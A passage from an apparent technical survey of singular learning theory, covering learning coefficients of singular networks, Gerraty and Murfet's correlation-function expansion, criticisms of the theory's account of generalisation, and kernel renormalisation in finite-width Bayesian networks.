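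A network with one neuron that squares its input, f(x) = b(ax)², has excess loss proportional to K = a⁴b² when the correct output is zero. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, studies networks of this type and finds that λ is 1/4 for the zero function but 1/2 for any other function the network can learn. The network outputs zero if the neuron does not respond to its input (a = 0) or if the output weight multiplies its response by zero (b = 0). Although these solutions make identical predictions, the local learning coefficient, computed from the volume near one solution, is 1/4 on the line a = 0 and 1/2 on the line b = 0 away from the crossing. The posterior therefore concentrates on the solutions with an inactive neuron. Weight settings with |a| above 1/2 have half of the prior probability but only 18% of the posterior probability at t = 100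 and 5% at t = 10,000.

Aoyagi and Watanabe found λ for two-layer linear networks of all layer sizes in 2005, according to *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024). Such a network computes BAx, where A and B are the weight matrices of the two layers. *Learning under Singularity* (2024) gives λ = 6 for a network with 3 inputs, 3 hidden neurons and 4 outputs whose true map has rank 3. The network has 21 weights, so d/2 is 10.5. λ is smaller because inserting any invertible 3 × 3 matrix and its inverse between the layers leaves the function unchanged. Such a matrix has 9 free entries, so only 21 − 9 = 12 directions change the function, and λ is half of 12. More directions are flat if the true map is zero. For that case, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives λ = 3N²/8 when the numbers of inputs, hidden neurons and outputs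 all equal the same even number N, while d/2 is N².

But very different networks can have the same λ and m. Graziani proves that λ and m have the same values at typical points as at some points where the set of functions a network can compute is itself singular. Learning more about the geometry requires averaging something other than K.

### From the partition function to expected products

Gerraty and Murfet extend Watanabe's method to the average of any suitable observable φ. They put φ inside the zeta function:

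ζ_φ(α) = ∫ φ(w) K(w)^α prior(w) dw.

If its pole closest to zero is at −μ and has order l, the unnormalised integral of φ × exp(−nK) × prior falls like n^(−μ)(log n)^(l−1). (They set β = 1, so t = n.) The average ⟨φ⟩ is this integral divided by Z, so

⟨φ⟩ ≈ constant × n^(−(μ−λ)) × (log n)^(l−m).

In the calculation of λ, contributions to the leading pole of ζ cannot cancel, because K^α is never negative. But an observable such as the product of two errors can take both signs, so its contributions may cancel and leave the leading pole with a coefficient of zero. The average then falls as a higher power of 1/n than one would expect from the loss alone.

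They apply this to the two-layer linear network. Write E = BA − B₀A₀ for the difference between the learned map and the true map B₀A₀. The errors on two inputs x and y are the vectors Ex and Ey, and the correlation function is their average inner product:

G_n(x, y) = ⟨(Ex)·(Ey)⟩ = xᵀ⟨EᵀE⟩y.

Each entry of BA is a sum of products of two weights, so EᵀE contains products of four weights. G_n is therefore a four-point function of the weights, plus lower-order terms if the true map is not zero. G_n is also linear in x and in y, so the single matrix ⟨EᵀE⟩ determines it for every pair of inputs.

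The result that Gerraty and Murfet announce is an expansion whose leading terms are

G_n(x, y) ≈ Σ n^(−i) x·(O_i y), with i = 1, 3/2, 2, 5/2, 3.

Each O_i is a symmetric matrix that depends on the true map, and its entries are integrals over surfaces associated with the lowest-loss set. The sign of the n⁻¹ term indicates whether the errors on x and y tend to point the same way. Choosing y so that this term vanishes exposes the next term. Restricting y further removes that term too. Gerraty and Murfet see this as a way to examine the geometry layer by layer.

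The leading matrix O₁ is related to the learning coefficient λ. If the loss is half the squared error, the average of G_n(x, x) over the inputs is exactly 2⟨K⟩, which is approximately 2λ/n for large n. When the inputs are also uncorrelated with mean square 1, the diagonal entries of O₁ add up to 2λ. O₁ therefore gives the total size of the errors, as λ does, and also how they are distributed over input directions.

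The list of powers is not always complete. For f(x) = abx with a true map of zero, G_n(x, y) = 2xy⟨K⟩, which by the formula for t⟨K⟩ above is (xy/n) × (1 − 2/log n) to a first approximation. The term with 1/log n is not a power of n. Such terms appear when m is greater than 1.

### What happens when the leading term cancels

Gerraty and Murfet tested the cancellation on a network with three inputs, one hidden neuron and one output. A is a 1 × 3 matrix and B is a single number b, so there are four weights. The true map is (1, 0, 0). They fixed x = (10, 10, 10), moved y around a circle, and at each angle fitted a power of n to the unnormalised integral of the product of the errors. The theory predicts that this integral scales as n^(−5/2), except when x and y are at right angles, because the leading term is then zero.

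A power law fitted well at most angles. Near a right angle the fit broke down, as they had expected, because several terms there have similar sizes. They calculate a coefficient of 0.241 for the next term at a right angle, but note that the breakdown makes its exponent difficult to extract from the data. The experiment therefore confirms where the leading term disappears, which is a weaker test than measuring the next term.

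The slides of their talk use G_n for both the unnormalised integral and the average, which decay at different rates. The condition bA = (1, 0, 0) defines a smooth curve in the space of four weights, with three directions leading away from it. The posterior is about n^(−1/2) wide in each of these directions, so Z falls like n^(−3/2) and λ = 3/2. The errors on x and y are each of size n^(−1/2), so together they contribute another factor of n⁻¹ to the integral, which then falls like n^(−5/2). Dividing by Z gives the average G_n, which falls like n⁻¹.

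One can calculate the next term by hand with a standard Gaussian prior on the four weights and uncorrelated inputs of mean square 1. In terms of the vector p = bA, the loss is exactly quadratic, and the prior density of p is proportional to K₁(|p|)/|p|, where K₁ is the Bessel function from the first section. The result is

G_n(x, y) ≈ (x·y)(1/n − 2.70/n²) + 11.80 x₁y₁/n².

The leading term is x·y/n, which is zero when x and y are orthogonal. It does not depend on what the network has learned, and would be the same if the true map were (0, 1, 0). The learned direction first appears in the term 11.80 x₁y₁/n². This term is smaller by a factor of n, and its coefficient depends on the prior. With a prior variance of 4, the coefficient would be 8.5.

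The formula also explains why the fit fails near the right angle as well as exactly at it. If x·y = 0.01 and x₁y₁ = −0.5, the two terms have opposite signs and cancel near n = 590. On a plot of log |G_n| against log n, where a power law is a straight line, the curve would drop sharply there.

The leading term does not show the learned direction because this network has only one output. In a linear network with N outputs and r hidden neurons, whose true map has rank r, the possible errors E are, to leading order, those that keep the rank at r. An input direction that the true map uses can have errors in all N output directions, while one that it does not use can have errors in only r of them. O₁ therefore multiplies the used directions by N and the unused ones by r. In the experiment, N and r were both 1. With two outputs and one hidden neuron, the factor would be 2 for the learned direction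 and 1 for the others, whatever the prior. In that case a correlation function shows at leading order which inputs the network uses, although in a linear network one could read this directly from the matrix BA.

The size of the leading term can also depend on what the network has learned. If the true map in the experiment is zero, then λ is 1/2 and G_n ≈ x·y/(3n), a third of its previous value. Most of the posterior probability is then near b = 0, where only one direction in weight space, rather than three, changes the output.

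### Which parts of the geometry an average measures

In the second half of their talk, Gerraty and Murfet describe where the coefficients in such expansions come from. After the change of coordinates, the exceptional divisor consists of several surfaces that may cross each other. They divide it into pieces according to which surfaces a point lies on: one surface only, the crossing of two, and so on. Near each piece, they expand the observable in powers of the distance from it. Every term then separates into an integral over the piece, which depends on the observable, and an integral across it, such as

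∫ u^γ exp(−nu^(2k)) du,

which contributes a fixed power of n. Adding up all pieces and all terms gives the average, after division by Z. Changing the observable changes the integrals over the pieces, while the available powers of n stay the same.

An ordinary minimum works this way too. For K = (a² + b²)/2, the exceptional divisor is the loop of directions around the minimum. The leading covariance of two observables is 2/t times the average, over all directions, of the product of their slopes in that direction. In the earlier example with slopes (1, 1) and (1, −1), this product is positive in some directions and negative in others, and its average over the loop is zero.

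At a singular minimum, two-point functions of the same posterior can depend on different sets of solutions. Take K = a⁴b² with the uniform prior again. As n grows, ⟨b²⟩ tends to 1/5, which is the average of b² along the line a = 0, where the neuron is inactive, weighted by the width of the low-loss region at each point. Since a² is zero on that line, ⟨a²⟩ gets its value from the line b = 0, where the neuron's output is discarded. It falls like 0.49 n^(−1/4) because the posterior probability of being near b = 0 shrinks.

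The division into pieces is not unique, though. The number of surfaces depends on the change of coordinates, even though the averages do not. For example, we can substitute a = v, b = vc in K = a⁴b², although K is already a product of powers. This gives v⁶c² with a volume factor |v|, so a new surface, v = 0, appears at the crossing. The formula for poles predicts a pole at −(1 + 1)/6 = −1/3 from this surface, but the zeta function 1/((4α + 1)(2α + 1)) has no pole there because the contributions from the different patches cancel. Mathematicians distinguish such candidate poles from actual poles, and *On the Divisorial Geometry of Volume Asymptotics of Sublevel Sets* (2026) emphasises this distinction throughout.

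### The hypothesis that these pieces match parts of a computation

The discussion so far has covered only the geometry of the loss. To draw conclusions about how a network works, we need to link this geometry to the network's computation. Murfet and Troiani (2025) propose such a link in *Programs as Singularities*. Their hypothesis, which they call structural Bayesianism, is that the internal structure of a program, and potentially of a neural network, is encoded in the geometry of the loss around it. If so, the posterior depends on both the function and how it is computed.

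They reason that each weight belongs to some step of the computation, so a small change to the weights is a small change to the algorithm. If the output stays the same, either the change was irrelevant or changes elsewhere compensated for it. The flat directions therefore show which trade-offs are possible between parts of the algorithm, and these depend on how the parts fit together. Murfet and Troiani find more detailed information in changes that preserve the output only up to some order. Their examples are noisy Turing machines, simple programs whose instructions are sometimes misread.

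The network f(x) = b(ax)² supports one part of the hypothesis, that two implementations of one function can have different geometry, but it also shows how much this difference depends on how the weights enter the function. The inactive neuron has the smaller λ because a is squared and b is not. If we replace a² with a new weight c ≥ 0, the network can represent the same functions, but the loss becomes K = c²b², and both lines have λ = 1/2 if the prior is uniform in c. If the prior is carried over from a instead, it is concentrated near c = 0, and the difference returns. Murfet and Troiani acknowledge that the geometric object they assign to a program depends on many choices of encoding. In a neural network, the architecture fixes most of these choices, so the geometry depends on the architecture as well as on what the network has learned.

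Gerraty and Murfet further propose that internal structure corresponds to the arrangement of the surfaces in the exceptional divisor and to the shape of the pieces. They compare the surfaces to the prime factors of a number. They also cite the McKay correspondence, a theorem that matches the surfaces over certain well-understood singularities one to one with the basic representations of a symmetry group. That theorem uses the minimal resolution, which has no unnecessary surfaces. In higher dimensions there is generally no unique minimal resolution, so Gerraty and Murfet would have to specify which surfaces count, or rely only on features that all resolutions share.

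Some parts of this argument are proved, while others are only sketched or proposed. Watanabe's theorem on Z(t) is proved under conditions that include an analytic loss (a strong form of smoothness that ReLU neurons, with their kinks, do not guarantee) and a model that can represent the truth exactly. Splitting averages into integrals over pieces follows what Gerraty and Murfet call a standard idea in geometry. In slides from August 2025, they state their expansion of G_n for linear networks and sketch the calculation. Elliott and Murfet listed the full paper as in preparation in May 2026, and Gerraty's website lists the talk but no paper. The match between pieces of the divisor and parts of a computation is a proposal, and the slides label it as one. The open tasks listed there include working out what the exceptional divisor means computationally.

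Even a complete proof for linear networks would leave a large gap, because it would not cover nonlinear activations. A linear network with one input and one output computes (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …)x, so the weights must satisfy only one condition, however many neurons there are. With a true map of zero, λ is 1/2 at any width. If each neuron applies tanh, the output is a series in x, x³, x⁵ and so on. To output zero, the network needs a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … = 0, a₁b₁³ + a₂b₂³ + … = 0, and the same for every higher odd power. Changes in one neuron can then no longer be freely offset by changes in others, so fewer directions are flat. A comment on the LessWrong post *learning zero and what slt gets wrong about it* makes the related point that λ is much lower for linear networks, and that activation functions whose series have few terms give similarly low values.

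The experiment also relied on the network being linear. In a linear network with three inputs, six numbers determine G_n for all pairs of inputs, and one can find the pairs where the leading term cancels by rotating a vector. In a nonlinear network, G_n can be a complicated function of x and y, with no simple rule for finding those pairs. Measurements on real networks also usually use a single value of n, as Gerraty and Murfet note, so they give only the sum of the terms in the expansion. A small correlation between two inputs could then mean that the leading term cancels or just that its coefficient is small, and only repeating the measurement at several values of n could distinguish these cases.

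## Whether the geometry explains generalisation

The learning coefficient λ describes how much of weight space lies close to the lowest loss. Watanabe proved that it also determines how quickly a Bayesian learner improves with more data, and some researchers think this explains why neural networks generalise. The objections to that explanation also affect what one can conclude from correlation functions.

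### Free energy and expected error

Take β = 1, and let the loss be minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct output. The free energy F_n is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model, averaged over the prior, gives to all n training outputs. Watanabe showed that for large n

F_n ≈ nL_n(w\*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

where L_n is the average loss on the n examples. The first term is the loss that remains even at the best weights. The others are the cost of not knowing those weights in advance.

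Wei and colleagues obtain the expected error by comparing the free energy for n + 1 examples with that for n. The difference is the loss on the new example when predictions average the probabilities from all weight settings over the posterior. Since λ log(n + 1) − λ log n ≈ λ/n, this averaged prediction has an expected excess loss of about λ/n. Watanabe proved this result, as he recounts in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007), but the subtraction alone does not prove it because it uses approximate free energies.

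People usually predict with one network. A network drawn from the posterior has an expected excess loss of (λ + ν)/n, where ν, the singular fluctuation, reflects how much the losses on individual examples vary over the posterior. At an ordinary minimum of a model that can represent the truth, λ and ν both equal d/2, so a single network has twice the error of the prediction averaged over the posterior. The limit t⟨K⟩ → λ in the previous sections has no ν because it used the loss over the full data distribution, which has no sampling noise.

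The gap between training and test loss also depends on ν. Watanabe's *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics and Machine Learning Theory* (2024) gives this gap for the averaged prediction as, to leading order, β times the posterior variance of the loss on a training example, averaged over the examples. That variance is a connected two-point function, the diagonal of the loss kernel of Adam and colleagues. So one can estimate the gap from a correlation function without knowing λ.

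These results require independent examples, an analytic loss and a prior that is positive at the best weights. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, also assumes "relatively finite variance", meaning that K(w) is at least some positive constant times the mean square of the per-example differences in loss between w and the best weights. The condition fails if two different functions both achieve the best fit to the data distribution, because K is zero for both but their per-example losses differ. It normally holds if the model can represent the true distribution. Watanabe warns in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (2010) that the errors may follow other laws if the model cannot represent the true distribution and the minimum is singular.

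A language model is unlikely to represent the distribution of text exactly, and neighbouring words are not independent. *Dead Directions* (2026) lists dependent samples among the cases its theory does not yet cover.

### What λ explains and what it leaves out

Aoyagi's formula for linear networks shows how large the effect can be. A network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden neurons, 10 outputs and no biases has 2,000 weights, so d/2 is 1,000. If the correct output is always zero, λ is 50. With 10,000 examples, the expected excess loss is 0.005, whereas using d/2 instead of λ would give 0.1. The network computes BAx, where BA is a 10 × 10 matrix. The hidden layer is wide enough for BA to be any such matrix, so λ is half the number of entries in BA, and adding more hidden neurons would not change it.

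This explains how a model can have far more weights than it seems to need and still improve quickly with data. The free energy also explains why the posterior can give more probability to a degenerate solution than to one that fits better. Suppose one region of weight space has a loss 0.01 lower than another's but a λ 10 higher. Ignoring constants, its free energy is lower only if 0.01n > 10 log n, which requires more than about 9,100 examples. With fewer, most of the posterior probability is in the region with the smaller λ. Levine describes this as a preference for simpler solutions, where "simpler" means a smaller λ, not fewer weights.

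However, λ does not identify what the network has learned. In the linear network with 100 hidden neurons, Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 50 for every true map, whether the outputs depend on all ten inputs or on none. With 10 hidden neurons, λ is 37.5 if the true map is zero and 50 if it has full rank, but any two maps of equal rank still have the same λ. To find out which inputs matter, one would need other averages, such as the matrix O₁ from the previous section.

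### Why a network's prior should suit the world

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, raises a more basic objection in the discussion of the LessWrong post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He argues that the theory shows a network's prior strongly favours some solutions over others, but does not show that this prior is good.

A Bayesian learner can generalise from few examples only if its prior assigns enough probability to functions like the true one. For a network, the prior probability of a function is the share of weight space that computes it, at least approximately. Singular learning theory describes how that share shrinks as the required precision increases. This argument uses no facts about the world, so it cannot explain why the functions that occupy a large share of weight space are the ones that describe photographs or text.

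Joar Skalse makes a similar argument with an example in *my criticism of singular learning theory* (2023). His model has 15 weights:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

Skalse gives an example in which the only data point is f(1) = 1. Both f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ fit it, and the constant seems the better guess. He argues that x⁴ has the lower λ because it leaves more weights free to vary, so the learner is biased towards the more complicated function. He calls the theory's generalisation result "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand" because the result guarantees good performance only relative to the prior built into the model.

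The example doesn't quite work as stated. If the inputs vary enough to determine the polynomial, each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2 by Aoyagi's rule for adding independent terms, so λ is 5/2 for both functions. They differ in the multiplicity m, which is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant, so the learner favours x⁴ only by a factor of order (log n)⁴, not by a power of n. The example works with a simpler model, f(x) = ax⁴ + b³, where λ is 2/3 if the truth is x⁴ and 1 if it is the constant 1. So a function with a low λ need not be one that people would call simple.

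In his reply, Murfet separates the question of how a model with very many weights can generalise at all from the question of why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. He thinks the theory comes close to answering the first, apart from doubts about its assumptions, but is far from answering the second. Skalse responds that this is exactly his criticism. He accepts that his polynomial is pathological and that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but he denies that the theorems establish this link.

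One commenter on Skalse's post offers a partial answer. If a three-neuron network generated the data and one trains a four-neuron network on it, the spare neuron adds flat directions and lowers λ. Simple truths, meaning those that need few neurons, are then easier to learn. The linear network with 10 hidden neurons behaves this way, but the one with 100 does not, so the effect depends on the architecture. Skalse adds that one must still assume that the world resembles a small network.

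He also doubts the assumption that the loss is analytic. For the kinked loss min(|a|, |b|), the lowest-loss set is again two crossing lines. With a uniform prior on the square between −1 and 1, the posterior probability that both weights are within 0.1 of zero, where the lines cross, tends to 10% as t grows, so the crossing never dominates. For the analytic loss a²b², this probability tends to 1, although it is only 42% at t = 1,000,000. ReLU networks have kinks too. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that λ is strictly undefined for them, but find that the average loss in small ReLU networks still varies with temperature as the theory predicts.

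### Whether the limit applies to real networks

The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob accepts Watanabe's theorems but argues that they describe a limit that real networks don't reach. He gives two reasons in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (SLT is singular learning theory). First, apart from those due to symmetries of the architecture, exact singularities are exceptional, because almost any small change to the data or the model destroys them. Second, even when the singularity is exact, the number of examples needed before λ describes the posterior can grow exponentially with some power of the number of weights.

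We can check the claim about small changes with the network f(x) = b(ax)² from the previous section. If the correct output is 0.01x² instead of zero, the excess loss is proportional to K = (a²b − 0.01)², and λ rises from 1/4 to 1/2. With the same uniform prior, t⟨K⟩ is 0.28 at t = 1,000 and 0.50 at t = 1,000,000. At the smaller t, the posterior is too wide for the difference between 0.01 and zero to matter much, so it behaves much as if the singularity were still there. This supports Vaintrob's claim that the limiting λ can be the wrong number. But it also shows that a singularity can shape the posterior at moderate n even if the true loss only comes close to having one.

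Symmetries also matter more than Vaintrob's argument suggests, at least in linear networks. He treats their effect as small compared with what people measure. In the network with 2,000 weights, they produce 1,900 flat directions regardless of the data, and these account for the whole difference between 1,000 and 50.

His example for the claim about exponential amounts of data, in *learning zero and what slt gets wrong about it*, is a network with one input, one output, 128 tanh neurons and no biases, which gives 256 weights. The correct output is zero. He splits the network's output into a series of increasingly complicated functions of x, whose contributions to the loss shrink rapidly. With n examples, only about (log n)² of these functions are large enough to detect. The value of λ estimated at that n (lambda-hat) cannot exceed half the number of detectable functions. His sampling experiment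 agrees with this quadratic growth in log n, whereas the theory predicts a constant.

He originally gave the limiting value as λ = 64, half the number of output weights, but Gerraty pointed out that the true λ is much lower. If all the input weights shrink together, the higher powers of x in the output become negligible, and only the first 11 odd powers constrain the output weights. The volume of the resulting region gives λ ≤ 260/46, or about 5.7.

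Vaintrob accepted the correction but said it does not change the fundamental issue. The size of the terms supports him. For inputs between −1 and 1, a neuron with input weight 1/2 and output weight 1 contributes at most about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ to the output through its x²¹ term. The loss depends on the square of this, about 2 × 10⁻²¹, which is too small to detect with any real data set.

Gerraty's other reply gives a counterexample to the general claim that the problem gets worse with size. In a linear network whose hidden layer is at least as wide as its inputs and outputs combined, λ is half the product of the numbers of inputs and outputs, regardless of width, so the amount of data needed should not grow exponentially with width. This seems right. If we scale the prior so that each entry of BA has variance 1, the network with 100 hidden neurons already has t⟨K⟩ of about 49 at t = 100, compared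 with a limit of 50. Gerraty adds that the same holds after a softmax, which turns outputs into probabilities, and probably for some ReLU networks.

Vaintrob agreed about linear networks, and his post had already listed two exceptions: highly symmetric tasks on linear models, and models with perhaps 20 weights. So the counterexample shows that a large singular network need not be far from the limit, but it does not refute the tanh example.

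Two experiments in Lakkapragada's *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) fit this division. For linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and r hidden neurons, the estimated λ followed the predicted curve r(200 − r)/2, with coefficients about 13% too small. For ordinary polynomials of degree up to 1,000, fitted to 500 examples, the estimates fell below half the number of coefficients. This is probably because high powers of x are nearly indistinguishable on the short interval the inputs came from, which makes the loss almost flat in many directions but exactly flat in none. Beyond degree 499, 500 examples also cannot determine all the coefficients. Lakkapragada instead suggests that restricting the inputs to a short interval makes different polynomials identical there and so creates singularities, but this cannot be the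 reason, because two different polynomials agree at only finitely many points.

Defenders of the theory reply that asymptotic formulas often work well before the limit is reached, and that only experiments can show when they do. Murfet reports that the free energy formula worked surprisingly well at relatively small n in a toy model. This result is compatible with Vaintrob's exception for very small models.

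### Covariances measured at finite n

Vaintrob's argument is about a limit, whereas experiments measure covariances at one value of n. The identity χ = −Cov[φ, ΔL] is exact at every t, so a susceptibility means the same thing whether or not the loss is singular. Vaintrob praises work on susceptibilities by Timaeus, a research organisation that applies singular learning theory to neural networks, and agrees that such results do not assume the singular approximation holds. He also regards lambda-hat as a sound measure of the volume of low-loss weights at a given precision.

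His objection does apply to the geometric interpretation of these measurements. Gerraty and Murfet's expansion assigns each power of n to pieces of the exceptional divisor. In the example with target 0.01x², a covariance measured at t = 1,000 would largely reflect the singularity at zero, which is not in the lowest-loss set of the actual problem. Measuring at only one n is not enough to distinguish this case from a true singularity. Such a measurement can reveal structure in the posterior, but it does not show that the structure comes from the exceptional divisor.

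Vaintrob expects networks of realistic size to need a different approximation, in which both the number of neurons and the number of examples are large. He cites a calculation for networks that learn addition modulo a prime, in which the leading part of the free energy comes from the distribution of weights across many neurons rather than from any single singularity.

### The posterior and gradient descent

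All of these results concern the Gibbs posterior, while real training uses stochastic gradient descent, which lowers the loss on small batches of examples. Bushnaq also raises this gap. Skalse considers it minor because he finds the Gibbs posterior and stochastic gradient descent empirically similar, but Murfet thinks it is larger than Skalse does.

For the loss a²b², gradient descent and the posterior can favour very different points. As in the two-weight example with target x, gradient descent with very small steps and no noise keeps a² − b² constant, so where a run ends depends on where it started. From uniformly random starts in the square, about 3.5% of runs end with both weights within 0.1 of the crossing, whereas 42% of the posterior probability lies in that region at t = 1,000,000. In the discussion of *My impression of singular learning theory*, which uses the same network, one commenter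 sees no mechanism that would attract gradient descent to such crossings. Another notes that this hardly matters here, since the network computes the same function at every point on the two lines.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets out conditions under which noise from small batches makes stochastic gradient descent approximately sample from a Gibbs posterior, at a temperature that rises with the step size and falls with the batch size. The batches must be small compared with the data set, and the gradient noise must change slowly with the weights and not vanish in any direction. The last condition is doubtful at the solutions of interest, because if a network fits every example perfectly, the gradient is zero on each of them, so the noise disappears and the weights stop moving.

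*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) likewise finds little a priori reason to expect gradient descent to prefer singular solutions. It cites proofs that the noise pushes weights along the lowest-loss set towards regions of low curvature, but low curvature is not the same as a small λ.

The most direct evidence for a connection comes from *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025), which models the late stage of training as diffusion through a porous material, where some regions are hard to reach. It finds that, for reasonable training settings, the weights settle locally into a Gibbs posterior at a changed temperature, corrected for how accessible each region is. Experiments on several models and data sets support this. Since the correction depends on the route that training takes, the local result does not imply that the posterior predicts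 how likely training is to end in one distant region rather than another.

Lakkapragada tested a stronger link, between changes in free energy and the time training takes. He trained 500 networks to add numbers modulo 53 and studied the 168 that grokked, meaning they memorised the training examples first and generalised only later. The time to grok was related to the estimated change in free energy, but the fit was weak. In a similar test on 60 very small networks, even the direction of the relationship depended on how he identified the transitions. The idea comes from chemistry, where reaction times depend on the barrier between two states as well as the difference between them, but he did not measure the barrier. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) still describes the theory's connection to gradient descent as conjectural.

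The gap between gradient descent and the Bayesian posterior matters less for covariances measured around one trained network. Gradient descent has already produced w\*, and the localised posterior only describes how the loss behaves nearby. These covariances can be accurate even if samples from the full posterior would rarely land near w\*. However, they cannot explain why training arrived there, and the gap matters again when someone uses a susceptibility to predict the effect of retraining.

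## Statistical physics of very wide networks

In singular learning theory, the number of examples n grows while the network stays the same size. Physicists usually let the network and the data grow together, with their ratio fixed, and call this the thermodynamic limit. The pressure of a gas is steady even though each molecule moves erratically, because the fluctuations average out. Similarly, some averages over a network's weights take nearly the same value in every sample from the posterior. These averages are called order parameters. If a few of them determine the network's predictions, physicists can describe those predictions without tracking the individual weights.

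### Infinite width and the first corrections

Take a network with N₀ inputs, N hidden neurons and one output,

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ_i v_i σ(w_i·x/√N₀),

where w_i holds the incoming weights of neuron i, v_i is its outgoing or readout weight, and σ is the nonlinearity. All weights have a standard Gaussian prior. The output is a sum of N independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian as N grows. Its two-point function is the kernel

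κ(x, x′) = ⟨σ(w·x/√N₀) σ(w·x′/√N₀)⟩.

With infinite N and a fixed number of examples, the kernel determines every prediction of the Bayesian network. The kernel depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them, so shuffling the pixels of all images in the same way does not change the predictions, as Fischer, René and colleagues (2022) note in *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*.

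The hidden neurons barely change in this limit. Each contributes only about 1/√N to the output, so a tiny adjustment to each is enough to fit the data. *Kernel shape renormalization* restates Radford Neal's observation from the 1990s that an infinitely wide network with D outputs behaves like D separate networks. The outputs use the same hidden neurons but don't share any learned features.

At finite width, the output is not exactly Gaussian. For a single input, the connected four-point function under the prior is

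⟨f⁴⟩ − 3⟨f²⟩² = (3/N) × (variance of the squared activation),

which is 6/N for a linear neuron whose activation has variance 1. Howard, Klinger and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian RG Flow in Neural Network Field Theories*, describe this in the language of field theory. An infinitely wide network with independent weights corresponds to a free field, in which two-point functions determine everything. Finite width adds interactions that weaken as the network gets wider, and training adds more because it makes the weights depend on each other. These corrections are small for a few examples, but they add up when n is comparable to N.

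### Replacing the weights with one number

Li and Sompolinsky (2020) worked out the limit of large n and N for linear networks in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, and later work extended it to nonlinear neurons. The calculation is short for a network with one hidden layer and one output if we integrate over the incoming weights first.

Let y be the list of n correct outputs, and let κ now also stand for the n × n matrix of kernel values on the training inputs. Assume that σ is odd, like tanh. For fixed readout weights, the outputs on the training inputs have mean zero and covariance Qκ, where

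Q = (1/N) Σ_i v_i².

If we treat these outputs as jointly Gaussian, the average of exp(−β|y − f|²/2) over the incoming weights is

det(1 + βQκ)^(−1/2) × exp(−½ yᵀ(1/β + Qκ)⁻¹y).

This depends on the readout weights only through Q. The Gaussian step is exact for linear neurons but an assumption for nonlinear ones, because the central limit theorem does not automatically cover n outputs at once when n is as large as N. *Kernel shape renormalization* calls the justification for this assumption informal.

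Next come the readout weights. Their prior gives Q a density proportional to Q^(N/2−1) exp(−NQ/2). Multiplying the two factors gives exp(−N S(Q)/2), where for large N

S(Q) = Q − log Q + (1/N) yᵀ(1/β + Qκ)⁻¹y + (1/N) log det(1 + βQκ).

S is the effective action. Because N multiplies S in the exponent, nearly all the probability lies close to the saddle point Q\*, where S is smallest. The network then behaves like an infinitely wide one with kernel Q\*κ instead of κ. This change is called kernel renormalisation.

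When β is large, Q\* is the positive solution of

Q² − (1 − n/N) Q − (n/N) R = 0, with R = yᵀκ⁻¹y/n.

R compares the size of the correct outputs with their expected size under the prior. If R = 1, Q\* = 1 and the kernel does not change. If R = 4, Q\* is 1.23 when N is ten times n, 2 when they are equal, and 3.26 when n is ten times N. The network's overall scale adjusts to the data, more completely in narrower networks. In the deep linear networks of Li and Sompolinsky, each additional hidden layer multiplies the kernel by the same factor.

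*Predictive power of a Bayesian effective action for fully-connected one hidden layer* (2024) tested the single-output theory on standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). It concluded that this global rescaling is a main effect of finite width in such networks.

### What a matrix of order parameters adds

A single number Q reveals little about what a network has learned. The average prediction for a new input x is

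κ(x, X) (1/(βQ) + κ)⁻¹ y,

where κ(x, X) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs. Changing Q has the same effect on this prediction as changing the temperature, and as β grows Q disappears from it altogether. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, summarise the research on this regime similarly: a fully connected network is equivalent to a fixed kernel with the best choice of regularisation.

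With D outputs, Q becomes a D × D matrix. Its entry Q_ab is the product of a hidden neuron's readout weights to outputs a and b, averaged over all hidden neurons, so it is a two-point function of the weights. *Kernel shape renormalization* measured Q by Langevin sampling on 1,000 greyscale images from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The off-diagonal entries were very small with ten times as many hidden neurons as images, but with equal numbers, the entries between cars, ships and trucks were about −0.1, in quantitative agreement with the theory.

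*Kernel shape renormalization* attributes the negative sign to learned features. If the network represents cars and trucks similarly, it needs opposing readout weights to tell them apart. But the same sign appears without any change in the hidden features. For D outputs and large β, the equation for Q still holds if R is the matrix with entries y_aᵀκ⁻¹y_b/n. Suppose the data consist of many pairs of one car and one truck, with kernel similarity 0.5 within each pair and zero between pairs. With labels of 0 and 1, the off-diagonal entry of Q\* is −0.21 for n = N and −0.03 for n = N/10. These values depend only on the labels and the kernel of the untrained network. The correlation therefore shows that cars and trucks are similar under the untrained kernel, and is weaker evidence of learned features than it first seems.

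A matrix Q is more informative in convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters to every patch of an image. Repeating the calculation gives the effective kernel

Σ_ij Q_ij κ_ij(x, x′),

where κ_ij compares patch i of one image with patch j of the other, and Q_ij is the average product of the readout weights for those two patches. *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks with multiple outputs* (2024) calls this local kernel renormalisation. At infinite width each patch is compared only with the patch at the same position, and all positions count equally. At finite width the data can give some pairs of patches more weight, and this does affect the average prediction even for large β. *When narrower is better* (2024) finds a similar effect in networks with parallel branches. Each branch has its own order parameter, and the branches differ more from each other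 as the network gets narrower.

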